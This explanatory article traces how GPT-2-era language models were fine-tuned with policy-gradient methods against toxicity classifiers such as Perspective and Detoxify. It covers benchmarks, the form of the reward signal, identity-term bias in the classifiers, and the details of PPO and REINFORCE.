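# Training language models against toxicity classifiers, 2019–2023, and its relation to preference training

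## Language models, toxicity classifiers and the idea of a reward

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text, usually from 0 to 1, by how likely readers are to find it rude, disrespectful or hateful. Technology companies built these classifiers to help websites moderate comments. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers also used them to train language models, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT, to write text that a classifier would score lower. Most of the experiments used versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards.

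A language model generates text, a classifier scores it for toxicity, and training adjusts the model to get better scores. The early models have fallen out of use, but chatbot developers still use much the same method with reward models, which are trained on people's choices between answers. How far this preference training grew out of the toxicity work is less clear than their similarity suggests.

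### How a language model comes to write insults

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the opening "My neighbour is a complete", a toy model with only three tokens to choose from might give "stranger" 0.5, "mystery" 0.3 and "idiot" 0.2. To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

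The model learns those probabilities in training. The developer runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This objective is the same for decent and vile sentences. If a fifth of the sentences with that opening end in "idiot", a model that fits the data well will give "idiot" a probability of about 0.2.

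Web text contains a fair amount of toxic language. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that a toxicity classifier scored 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus at 0.5 or more, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. The share was 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. Even a few per cent matters, because anyone who samples from a model often will eventually get toxic output. The most toxic of 100 GPT-2 samples generated without a prompt had an expected score of 0.65.

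Toxicity also depends on the prompt. CTRL is a model that accepts a code for the kind of text wanted. When it wrote without a prompt, its text was much less toxic with the Wikipedia code, but most of that advantage disappeared when it had to continue sentences from the web.

### Where the scores come from

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the best-known toxicity classifier, explains in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* that it counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation. Because this definition depends on how readers react, the labels have to come from readers.

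Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) developed the procedure in *Ex Machina*, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked paid crowd-workers whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment, and collected at least ten answers per comment. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to learn from, so the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked, of which 16.9% were attacks. Agreement among the workers was moderate, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

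If seven of ten annotators see an attack in a comment, its label can be 1 (the majority's view) or 0.7 (the share who see an attack). This choice determines what the classifier's output means. A score of 0.7 is the probability that most annotators would see an attack if the classifier was trained on majority labels, but the predicted fraction who would see one if it was trained on shares. Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on shares worked better, even for predicting the majority's view.

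Jigsaw released toxicity labels in the same style, and they became the public training data of the field through three competitions:

- The 2018 competition used Wikipedia comments. Jigsaw had about 160,000 of them rated by 5,000 crowd-workers. The labels are yes or no, by majority, according to TensorFlow, the Google software library that distributes a copy.
- For 2019 the source was Civil Comments, a defunct commenting system that had served about 50 English-language news sites. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, describe 1.8 million comments and a scale with four options: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Here the label is the share of raters. They did not see the comment to which the writer was replying, as the notes from TensorFlow point out.
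- In 2020 contestants combined the two sets to build a classifier for several languages.

A label made this way depends on who rated the comment. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+, other things being equal. The label also depends on which comments the websites attracted. Raters found 8% of all Civil Comments toxic but 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people, and a classifier can easily learn from such data to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

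Two classifiers supplied most of the scores in the experiments. One is Perspective API, a Jigsaw web service that will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers send it text and get back a number, but they never see the model. In 2020 the model was a convolutional network, an older type of neural network, trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, a transformer that reads raw bytes and was trained on 38 million human-labelled records. Perspective scores from 2020 and from late 2022 are therefore not strictly comparable.

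Detoxify, which Laura Hanu built at the company Unitary in 2020, is free to download and runs on a researcher's own machine. It contains one model for each of the three competitions. The developers warn in the notes to *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the model for the 2019 data, that a comment containing swear words will probably score as toxic whatever its tone or intent.

### From a score to a training signal

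Neural networks learn by differentiation. For each weight, the training program computes how a tiny change would alter the error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. This works for next-token prediction, where the error varies smoothly with the probabilities, but not for the toxicity of sampled text. Suppose a small change in the weights lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.200 to 0.199. The program still draws either "idiot" or another word, and the sentence still scores either 0.90 or 0.05, so the program can't differentiate the score through the draw. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) adds that detectors score whole texts and give no feedback on individual tokens. Perspective presents a further obstacle because it returns only a number, without derivatives.

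Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling some texts, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that the better-scoring ones become more likely. The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. In the toy example, the rule is the three numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The *reference model* is a frozen copy from before training, which keeps those numbers even when the policy changes. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise. Here it is usually one minus the toxicity score, so a sentence with a toxicity of 0.90 has a reward of 0.10.

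Although the reward of one sampled text has no slope, the average reward over everything the policy might write does. For a prompt x and continuations y it is

J = Σ p(y|x) · r(x, y),

where p is the policy's probability and r the reward. If the "stranger" and "mystery" sentences each earn 0.95 and the "idiot" sentence 0.10, the average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. Since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, the slope of J is

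∇J = average over sampled y of [ r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y|x) ].

Everything on the right-hand side is available, since the policy supplies the samples and the derivative of its log-probabilities, and the classifier supplies only a number. Methods that use this identity are called policy gradient methods.

In the toy model, each word has its own adjustable weight, and the softmax function turns the three weights into probabilities. Under the formula, the average push on a word's weight is its probability times its reward minus the mean reward, or +0.085 for "stranger", +0.051 for "mystery" and −0.136 for "idiot". After many small steps the probabilities reach roughly 0.74, 0.24 and 0.02, and the average reward has risen from 0.78 to 0.93. Training has also reduced variety among the harmless words. "Mystery" has the same reward as "stranger" but has become rarer, because it started with a lower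 probability and so got a smaller push.

*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over tokens that the policy would draw, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. Here that is

0.74 ln(0.74/0.5) + 0.24 ln(0.24/0.3) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.2) ≈ 0.19 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions give 0. The measure is not symmetric: with the reference model's draws and the ratio turned over, the same pair gives 0.33. Researchers have used both directions to hold a policy near its starting point.

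*Perplexity* is a rough check on whether the text still reads like language. A second language model assigns a probability to each token in the text, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the product is 0.0125 and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.0125, or about 4.3. This means the second model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 4.3 tokens each time. Lu and colleagues report a perplexity of 11.3 for the output of GPT-2 before further training, measured with a larger GPT-2. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but repetitive text also scores low.

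### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Researchers needed a common set of prompts to compare methods. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the open replica of GPT-2's corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves, and the other 77,000 are the more interesting test. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

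*Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. With two invented prompts and four continuations each, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The referee walked over and" | 0.08, 0.12, 0.31, 0.74 | 0.74 | yes |
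| "She opened the letter and" | 0.05, 0.09, 0.22, 0.40 | 0.40 | no |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.74 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.57, and toxicity probability is 1/2 = 0.50. The average of the eight scores is 0.25. The first two metrics describe a model's worst behaviour over repeated tries, and they go up with the number of tries.

For the smallest GPT-2, the figures were 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce the 0.48, so that figure does not mean that half of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic.

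The metrics are also only as accurate as Perspective. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2, and their judgments matched Perspective's classifications for 88% of the documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. At that point, nobody in these experiments had trained a model to get low toxicity scores from Perspective.

### The methods to beat

Four alternatives to training against a classifier recur as baselines. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) continues ordinary training on text that a classifier has rated non-toxic. The other three leave the model's weights unchanged and steer it during generation. PPLM uses the gradients of a small classifier to shift the model's internal activations before each token, which is possible because activations, unlike words, vary smoothly. GeDi reweights the candidate tokens using a second language model that can generate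 text in either a toxic or a non-toxic mode. *DExperts* (2021) favours tokens to which an "expert" model, fine-tuned on non-toxic text, assigns a higher probability than an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text does. Generating text with DExperts takes two to three times as long as with the base model, and PPLM is about a hundred times slower than DExperts.

PPLM's results show how much the experimental set-up can affect toxicity scores. Gehman and colleagues reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.32 for PPLM on non-toxic prompts, the best of any method they tried, but they drew only 10 continuations per prompt to save computing time. Lu and colleagues used 25 continuations and a larger GPT-2, and PPLM scored 0.52, hardly better than the untreated model. Because the base models differ, the number of continuations may not explain the whole gap, but drawing fewer certainly lowered the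 first score.

The main experiments came in this order:

- **2019:** Researchers at OpenAI fine-tune GPT-2 by policy gradient, with a penalty on KL divergence. Their reward comes from human comparisons of texts, not from a toxicity classifier.
- **2022:** Lu and colleagues train GPT-2 with Perspective's score as the reward, once by a standard policy-gradient method and once by their own method, Quark.
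- **2022:** DeepMind trains a dialogue model, Sparrow, partly on the output of a classifier that predicts whether a reply breaks a rule.
- **2023:** Tomasz Korbak and colleagues score pretraining text with Detoxify and train new models on it from scratch.

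## Choosing the classifier and turning its output into a reward

A toxicity classifier that works well for moderating comments can make a poor reward. Moderators apply it to text that people wrote for other people, whereas training favours whatever text gets the best score. Before training, the researcher has to choose a classifier, which number to take from it, and how much text to score at once.

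### The choice of scorer

The candidate that needs the least compute is a bag-of-words model, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights in a text. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) compared one with several neural networks on the 1.8 million Civil Comments. The bag-of-words model had an AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one, of 0.949, compared with 0.970 for the best of the standard networks. Both detected only about half of the toxic comments.

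That gap is modest for moderation, but a bag-of-words classifier is a problem as a reward because it ignores word order. "She is kind and he is not an idiot" contains the same words as "He is an idiot and she is not kind", so the two sentences get the same score. A policy trained on such scores can learn little beyond which words to avoid.

Several experiments therefore used BERT or RoBERTa, neural networks that take word order into account. Their developers trained them on large amounts of unlabelled text, and other researchers then fine-tuned them on labelled comments. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) used a BERT scorer with 110 million parameters, slightly fewer than the GPT-2 model trained against it. Researchers can run a scorer of that size on their own hardware, keep its weights fixed throughout training, and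 retrain it if it has a known bias.

Others can also reuse a trained classifier. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), Saleh and colleagues believed they were the first to propose reinforcement learning against toxicity in open-ended conversation. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used their classifier, trained on data from Jigsaw's 2018 competition, for one of its rewards.

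The commercial option was Perspective, which was trained on far more data than a university group could label. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note that it performed poorly in real-world tests, but better than academic hate-speech models. It was free and took about a tenth of a second to respond, so scoring 200,000 samples one after another would take about five and a half hours, which is tolerable for a day-long training run.

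Researchers who used Perspective had no control over the classifier. Jigsaw changed the model without version numbers, so two runs some months apart might not have had the same reward. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the documentation omits. This hardly matters for continuations of 20 or 50 tokens. But in a long chatbot answer, nothing the policy wrote after the first few sentences would affect its reward.

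Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, so a new project needs another classifier. Hartmann and colleagues find no full replacement. Detoxify is trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits its definition of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's free moderation service, like the one behind Perspective, may change without notice. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two newer safety classifiers with downloadable weights, take their definition of harmful text from a prompt. This makes them flexible, but the wording of the prompt becomes part of the reward function.

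### Label, probability or log-odds

Most classifiers compute an unbounded score and then convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that a text is non-toxic, the unbounded score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The reward can be the log-odds, the probability, or a hard label that shows only whether p is above a threshold.

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li et al., 2020) used hard labels. The classifier gave each sentence a 0 or a 1, and a 0 added a penalty to the training loss. Hard labels are easy to interpret, and the policy gains nothing by improving the score of a sentence already labeled harmless. But they discard most of the information in the classifier's score. With a threshold of 0.5, sentences with toxicity scores of 0.95 and 0.55 are labeled the same, and if every sample in a batch gets the same label, the labels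 do not show which samples were better.

The result then depends on the threshold, which is hard to set sensibly. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of comments, half of which were toxic. Suppose 0.7 is an accurate probability on that set. On a website where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment scoring 0.7 is toxic fall from 0.7/0.3 to (0.7/0.3) × (0.08/0.92) ≈ 0.20, a probability of about 0.17. A rule that labels everything above 0.7 as toxic would catch many comments there that are probably harmless.

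A probability keeps the gradations, but it flattens out at both ends:

| Log-odds of "non-toxic" | Probability of "non-toxic" | Gain in probability over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.002 |

Each row adds the same amount to a log-odds reward, but a probability reward barely increases after the third row. This is a practical problem because most language model outputs fall near the bottom of the table. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* reports a mean toxicity score of 0.016 for GPT-2 on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts. If the reward is one minus that score, GPT-2 starts with an average of 0.984, and a perfect policy could gain only another 0.016.

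Hugging Face's developers trained only on prompts with a toxicity above 0.3, so that toxic continuations would be more common. They also tried three forms of reward from a RoBERTa classifier: the probability of the "neutral" label, the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw output for "neutral" before the softmax. Training converged most smoothly with the raw output. This is not quite the log-odds, which in a classifier with two labels is the difference between the two raw outputs. If both outputs rise by the same amount, the reward increases even though the probability of "neutral" does not change.

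In a preliminary test, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the true log-odds from a classifier of positive and negative product reviews as the reward.

The smoother signal from log-odds has two drawbacks. First, an already harmless sentence gets as much reward for moving from 0.982 to 0.998 as a doubtful one gets for moving from 0.5 to 0.88, so training keeps pushing the policy towards ever more inoffensive text. Second, the average log-odds can rise even when some of the text becomes more toxic. If one pair of continuations has log-odds of 4 and −2 and another has 8 and −4, the average doubles from 1 to 2, although the second pair contains the most toxic text. The average probability of being non-toxic falls from 0.55 to 0.51, which correctly ranks the second pair lower. Probability is therefore safer when the aim is to reduce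 the share of toxic text, while log-odds are more practical when toxic samples are so rare that the probability barely moves.

### Whole text or sentence by sentence

Peng and colleagues scored one complete sentence at a time. If one sentence in a paragraph is an insult, a single reward at the end penalises the harmless sentences as much as the insulting one. Scoring single words misses context, since, as they point out, a sentence may quote toxic speech in order to condemn it.

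Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested the difference with Perspective. Their whole-text reward is 1 − P(y), where P is the toxicity score and y the complete output, and the policy receives it at the last token. In the sentence-level version they query Perspective after each sentence and reward the change:

r_j = P(y_1 … y_{j−1}) − P(y_1 … y_j).

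A sentence that makes the text so far more toxic gets a negative reward, and one that makes it less toxic gets a positive reward. Here is the calculation for an invented text with invented scores, taking the score of an empty text as 0:

| Sentence | Score of the text so far | Reward for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The referee blew his whistle. | 0.06 | 0 − 0.06 = −0.06 |
| The idiot had missed the foul. | 0.62 | 0.06 − 0.62 = −0.56 |
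| The match went on in the rain. | 0.48 | 0.62 − 0.48 = +0.14 |

The whole-text reward would be 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, which would not show which sentence lowered it. Sentence-level rewards assign nearly all of the penalty to the second sentence. They add up to −0.48 because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. This total is always the whole-text reward minus 1, so the two versions rank complete texts identically and differ only in when the policy gets the information.

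The third sentence gets a reward of 0.14 only because it dilutes the insult. The policy still can't gain by insulting someone and then changing the subject, because the total reward depends on the final score. Perspective's length limit would also make the formula useless in long texts, since the score stops changing beyond character 501 and every further sentence gets a reward of exactly zero.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large separately with whole-text and sentence-level rewards, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Outputs were at most 48 tokens long, enough for a few sentences. Expected maximum toxicity over four continuations per prompt, averaged over three training runs, was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 after training on whole-text rewards and 0.081 after training on sentence-level rewards. Perplexity rose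 from 9.58 to 11.75 with whole-text rewards but only to 9.77 with sentence-level rewards, so the sentence-level model also stayed closer to the original's fluency. Both trained models scored lower on toxicity than DExperts (0.136), the whole-text model only slightly. These scores are not comparable with the 0.51 that Gehman and colleagues reported for GPT-2, because they use only four continuations per prompt.

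The two runs also differed in their penalty for departing from the original model, which Wu and colleagues weighted at 0.3 in the whole-text run and 0.1 in the sentence-level run. They searched the same grid of settings for both runs and picked those that gave similar perplexity. In their search, a heavier penalty meant lower perplexity and higher toxicity, so it may account for some of the whole-text model's extra toxicity, but it cannot explain that model's higher perplexity. The result supports sentence-level rewards as the better overall trade-off but does not show how large the benefit would be at an equal penalty. The sentence-level run also needed several queries per sample, so its faster progress per training step overstates the saving.

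Researchers must also decide whether to score the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues scored the prompt and continuation together in their preliminary test, while Wu and colleagues scored only the model's output. Scoring the output alone prevents a toxic prompt from lowering the reward for every continuation. But if the prompt is "Everyone says she is stupid, and" and the model adds "they are right", the output looks harmless by itself.

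### Testing the classifier on generated text

Classifiers are trained on comments that people wrote, so they may make errors on a language model's output, which can differ from those comments. Peng and colleagues checked for this before training. Their main classifier judges whether a sentence describes socially acceptable behaviour and began as a model trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a rude boy and a polite one. They also built a BERT classifier for toxicity and another for sentiment. Small GPT-2 models, each fine-tuned on one of five corpora, continued sentences from that corpus. At least three crowd-workers then labelled each of 100 to 400 continuations per corpus, and the majority label counted as correct.

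The classifiers were less accurate on generated text in all five cases. They agreed with the crowd-workers on 81% to 91% of the generated sentences, compared with 88% to 95% accuracy on held-out sentences from the original corpora. Peng and colleagues concluded that the shift was probably inconsequential, but that is too favorable for toxicity, where accuracy fell from 94.3% to 86.8% and the error rate more than doubled. With 400 sentences, sampling error is only about three percentage points either way. Some of the drop may come from the change of judges, since the original sentences had the corpus's own labels and crowd-workers labeled the generated ones.

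Even a perfect result in this test would not guarantee accuracy after training, because training changes the text that the classifier scores. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are toxic. The classifier flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 30 of the 900 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96%. If training eliminates everything the classifier flags, 870 harmless and 10 toxic sentences remain. Accuracy rises to 98.9%, but the classifier misses all the remaining toxic sentences. Those ten earn the same reward as harmless text, so the reward does not discourage the policy from writing more like them.

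Ziegler and colleagues describe the same problem for reward models, which learn from human comparisons of the original model's output and then score a policy that writes differently. They collected new human judgments during training and retrained the reward model on them, which helped with summaries but made no difference in simpler style tasks. A fixed toxicity classifier is not corrected during training, so researchers need to have people judge the output afterward, as Peng and colleagues did.

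### Mentions of minority groups

Classifiers predictably give high toxicity scores to some harmless sentences that mention identity groups, so this error can be dealt with in advance. Jigsaw slides published by the conference organiser Data Council list a toxicity score of 0.82 for the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." If the reward is one minus the score, this sentence gets 0.18, and training makes it rarer, along with real abuse.

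*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced such scores to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments but 0.5% of all the comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If that share holds for the whole collection, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). Treating every comment that contains the word as toxic would therefore be right more often than not on this data, and the classifier has too few harmless examples to learn the difference between attacking gay people and mentioning them.

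Dixon and colleagues therefore supplemented the 127,820 training comments with 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They matched the passages by length because toxic comments tend to be short. On artificial sentences such as "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything", AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the choice of examples mattered. The classifier performed about as well as before on ordinary comments.

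Another remedy is to train the classifier to predict which groups a comment mentions as well as whether it is toxic. Vaidya and colleagues did this with nine identity labels. They measured the effect with a test from Borkan and colleagues, which checks whether toxic comments that don't mention a group score higher than harmless comments that do. For the four groups with the most false alarms (gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people), the result improved by about 5% to 7%. Predicting subtypes of toxicity, such as threats and insults, brought no improvement. Training for the identity model also weighted errors on harmless comments about these groups three times as heavily, so the extra labels may not account for all of the improvement.

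Faal and colleagues applied the idea to a reward model. They trained BERT on the same 1.8 million comments with six tasks:

- whether the comment is toxic
- which of six subtypes of toxicity it contains
- which genders it mentions
- which religions it mentions
- which races or ethnicities it mentions
- which sexual orientations it mentions

All six tasks share BERT's 12 layers, and each has its own small output layer. The training loss is the sum of the six losses, so the shared layers have to represent who a comment is about as well as how hostile it is. Training runs for two epochs (passes through the data) on the five auxiliary tasks, then three on all six. During reinforcement learning, only the toxicity output serves as the reward.

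For the toxicity task, Faal and colleagues labeled a comment toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and non-toxic only if none did. This excluded about 396,000 comments, more than a fifth of the total, that a minority of raters called toxic. The classifier therefore learned from the clearer cases, but a policy in training may well produce borderline ones.

Training BERT on all six tasks instead of toxicity alone raised precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) from 0.83 to 0.89 and recall (the share of toxic comments that are flagged) from 0.71 to 0.90. Faal and colleagues gave no error rates for individual groups, and they removed all five auxiliary tasks at once, so the comparison does not show whether the identity labels made the classifier fairer. Their evidence that it did is indirect and comes from the output of the GPT-2 model they trained against the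 classifier.

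## Fine-tuning by policy gradient against the classifier

With a classifier in place, training repeats one short routine thousands of times. Faal and colleagues, who used their BERT classifier to train a small GPT-2, ran it on batches of prompts in this order:

1. Draw a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. Sample a continuation of up to 20 tokens from the policy.
3. Score the continuation with the classifier, and deduct an amount that depends on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model.
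4. Subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect for this prompt. The remainder is the *advantage*.
5. Adjust the policy's weights so that the continuation becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### One update in numbers

A toy policy continues "The new referee is" with "useless" (probability 0.5), "strict" (0.3) or "late" (0.2). In this example it draws "strict", and the classifier's reward is 0.9. The policy already gives "strict" a higher probability than the reference model does, which reduces the reward by 0.2. At Faal and colleagues' starting setting, a reduction of 0.2 means the policy's probability is about 7.4 times the reference model's. Their baseline is the net reward of the greedy continuation, produced by taking the most probable token every time. Here that is "useless", with a net reward of 0.4. The advantage of "strict"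 is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3, so "strict" should become more likely.

The rule for the adjustment is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It applies the policy-gradient formula from the first section, the average of r(y) ∇log p(y) over sampled text. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show why subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change that average, provided b does not depend on which text the policy drew. Since p(y) ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y), the baseline contributes nothing:

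Σ p(y) b ∇log p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. If nearly all samples earn rewards between 0.90 and 0.98, training on the raw rewards raises the probability of each by about the same amount, and the small differences emerge only after many samples. With a baseline of 0.95, training immediately raises the probability of samples that score above 0.95 and lowers that of samples that score below it.

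For a softmax, the rule raises the drawn word's weight by the advantage times one minus its probability, and lowers every other word's weight by the advantage times that word's probability. Here the drawn word, "strict", gets +0.21, while "useless" gets −0.15 and "late" gets −0.06. Applying these changes in full gives "useless" a probability of 0.435, "strict" 0.374 and "late" 0.190. The probability of "late" falls slightly even though the classifier never scored it. Single samples often cause such errors, which cancel out only over many draws.

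### The clipped ratio in PPO

Writing 20 tokens takes 20 runs of the model, one after another, so it is tempting to take several training steps on each batch of samples. But after the first step the samples come from an outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps with the plain policy-gradient loss often change the policy destructively. PPO, the method they introduced, divides the new probability of each token by its probability at the time of sampling. With advantage A, it maximises

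min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Faal and colleagues set ε to 0.1. In the toy example the ratio for "strict" is 0.374 / 0.3 ≈ 1.25, above the limit of 1.1, so the expression equals 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33. It would equal 0.33 for any higher ratio too. Its slope is therefore zero, and another pass over the same sample has no reason to raise "strict" further.

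Taking the minimum matters when an update moves a probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a toxic continuation with an advantage of −0.3 has become more likely, with a probability ratio of 1.25. The unclipped term is −0.375 and the clipped term is −0.33. PPO uses the lower, unclipped term, which still has a nonzero gradient, so training can make the continuation less likely again.

A single step can still be too large, as the jump from 1 to 1.25 shows, and clipping only stops later steps from adding to it. On the first pass over a batch, every ratio is 1 and PPO's gradient equals that of REINFORCE with a baseline. Faal and colleagues took two steps per batch, so clipping could affect only the second, and their method was closer to plain REINFORCE than the name PPO suggests.

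They also departed from the usual form of PPO in their baseline. Normally a second network, called the critic or value network, learns to predict the reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline. They instead used the reward of the model's greedy continuation, a method from Rennie and colleagues' work on image captions that needs no second network, only one extra continuation per prompt. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, got better results from a different baseline with no extra computation. GPT-2's greedy continuation is usually harmless, so the baseline is usually close to the maximum reward. Harmless samples then have advantages close to zero, and the policy learns mainly from the toxic samples, which are rare.

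### Peng and colleagues: halving bad behaviour in stories

Peng and colleagues had published a simpler procedure in 2020. They used the smallest GPT-2, as did Faal and colleagues. OpenAI originally listed this model at 117 million parameters and later corrected the figure to 124 million. Peng and colleagues mainly targeted a broader category than toxicity. Their classifier, first trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, flagged *non-normative* sentences, which describe behaviour people would disapprove of. One generated example is "He considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy."

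The stories came from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday tales; *Plotto*, a catalogue of stock plots; and summaries of science-fiction films and series from fan-written wikis. GPT-2 was first fine-tuned in the ordinary way on one of these corpora. In the second round, it generated 60 tokens after each sentence it was given from the corpus, and the program kept the text up to the first full stop. The classifier labelled that text, and the label was used in the training loss. Because GPT-2 overfitted easily on so little text, the researchers froze most of the attention weights and trained only one-twelfth. The best science-fiction model trained this way on 24,000 sentences.

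They repeated the procedure with their toxicity classifier on GPT-2 models that they had first fine-tuned on internet comments, in one case only toxic ones and in the other an even mix. The figures are shares of bad continuations before and after the second round:

| Starting model | Flagged by the classifier | Judged bad by crowd-workers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% | nearly unchanged |
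| *Plotto* | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% | nearly unchanged |
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% | nearly unchanged |
| Toxic comments only | 59% → 28% | 57% → 31% | 55 → 62 |
| Mixed comments | 38% → 25% | 33% → 29% | 51 → 60 |

Human judges confirmed the direction of the change every time, but its size is less certain. Two of the story test sets, ROCStories and *Plotto*, had only 50 items each, so a difference between two percentages has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The drop for ROCStories is well outside that margin, and the drop for *Plotto* is only just outside it. The science-fiction figures come from 300 continuations per model, each rated by at least four judges, and the drop of 8 points slightly exceeds the margin of about 7.

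For the mixed comments, crowd-workers saw a 4-point drop, which is well within the margin of error for 200 items, while the classifier measured a 13-point drop. The gap was similar for science fiction, at 19 points by the classifier and 8 by people. In both cases, the classifier had also been used to train the model.

Perplexity held steady for the stories but rose by 14% and 19% in the two toxicity runs, possibly because those runs fine-tuned the model away from text it had just learned to imitate.

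### The loss that Peng and colleagues published

It is hard to tell from the equations why this worked. In the first version of the paper, *Fine-Tuning a Transformer-Based Language Model to Avoid Generating Non-Normative Text*, the loss for a sentence s with n words to predict is

loss(s) = (1/n) Σ −log p(word) + r(s), where r(s) = (1 − norm(s)) × ρ × (1 − 0.05 i).

The label norm(s) is 1 for an acceptable sentence and 0 for a bad one, ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and i counts the training rounds. The penalty therefore shrinks by a twentieth of its initial size each round. A positive r(s) is a penalty, although the paper calls r(s) a reward.

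Training adjusts the weights according to the slope of the loss, but r(s) is a fixed number for a given sentence, say 0.5, and doesn't change with the weights. Adding it makes the loss larger without altering the direction in which the weights should move. A program that followed this formula literally would therefore update the model the same way whether the sentence was good or bad.

In the later version, Peng and colleagues made the penalty a multiple of the sentence's own word loss. This penalty has a gradient, but it apparently points in the wrong direction. The word loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the words, so reducing it makes them more likely. If GPT-2 has just written those words and the penalty doubles the loss, training reinforces a bad sentence twice as strongly as a good one. A textbook policy gradient minimises −A log p, where the advantage A is negative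 for bad text, so training makes a bad sentence less likely.

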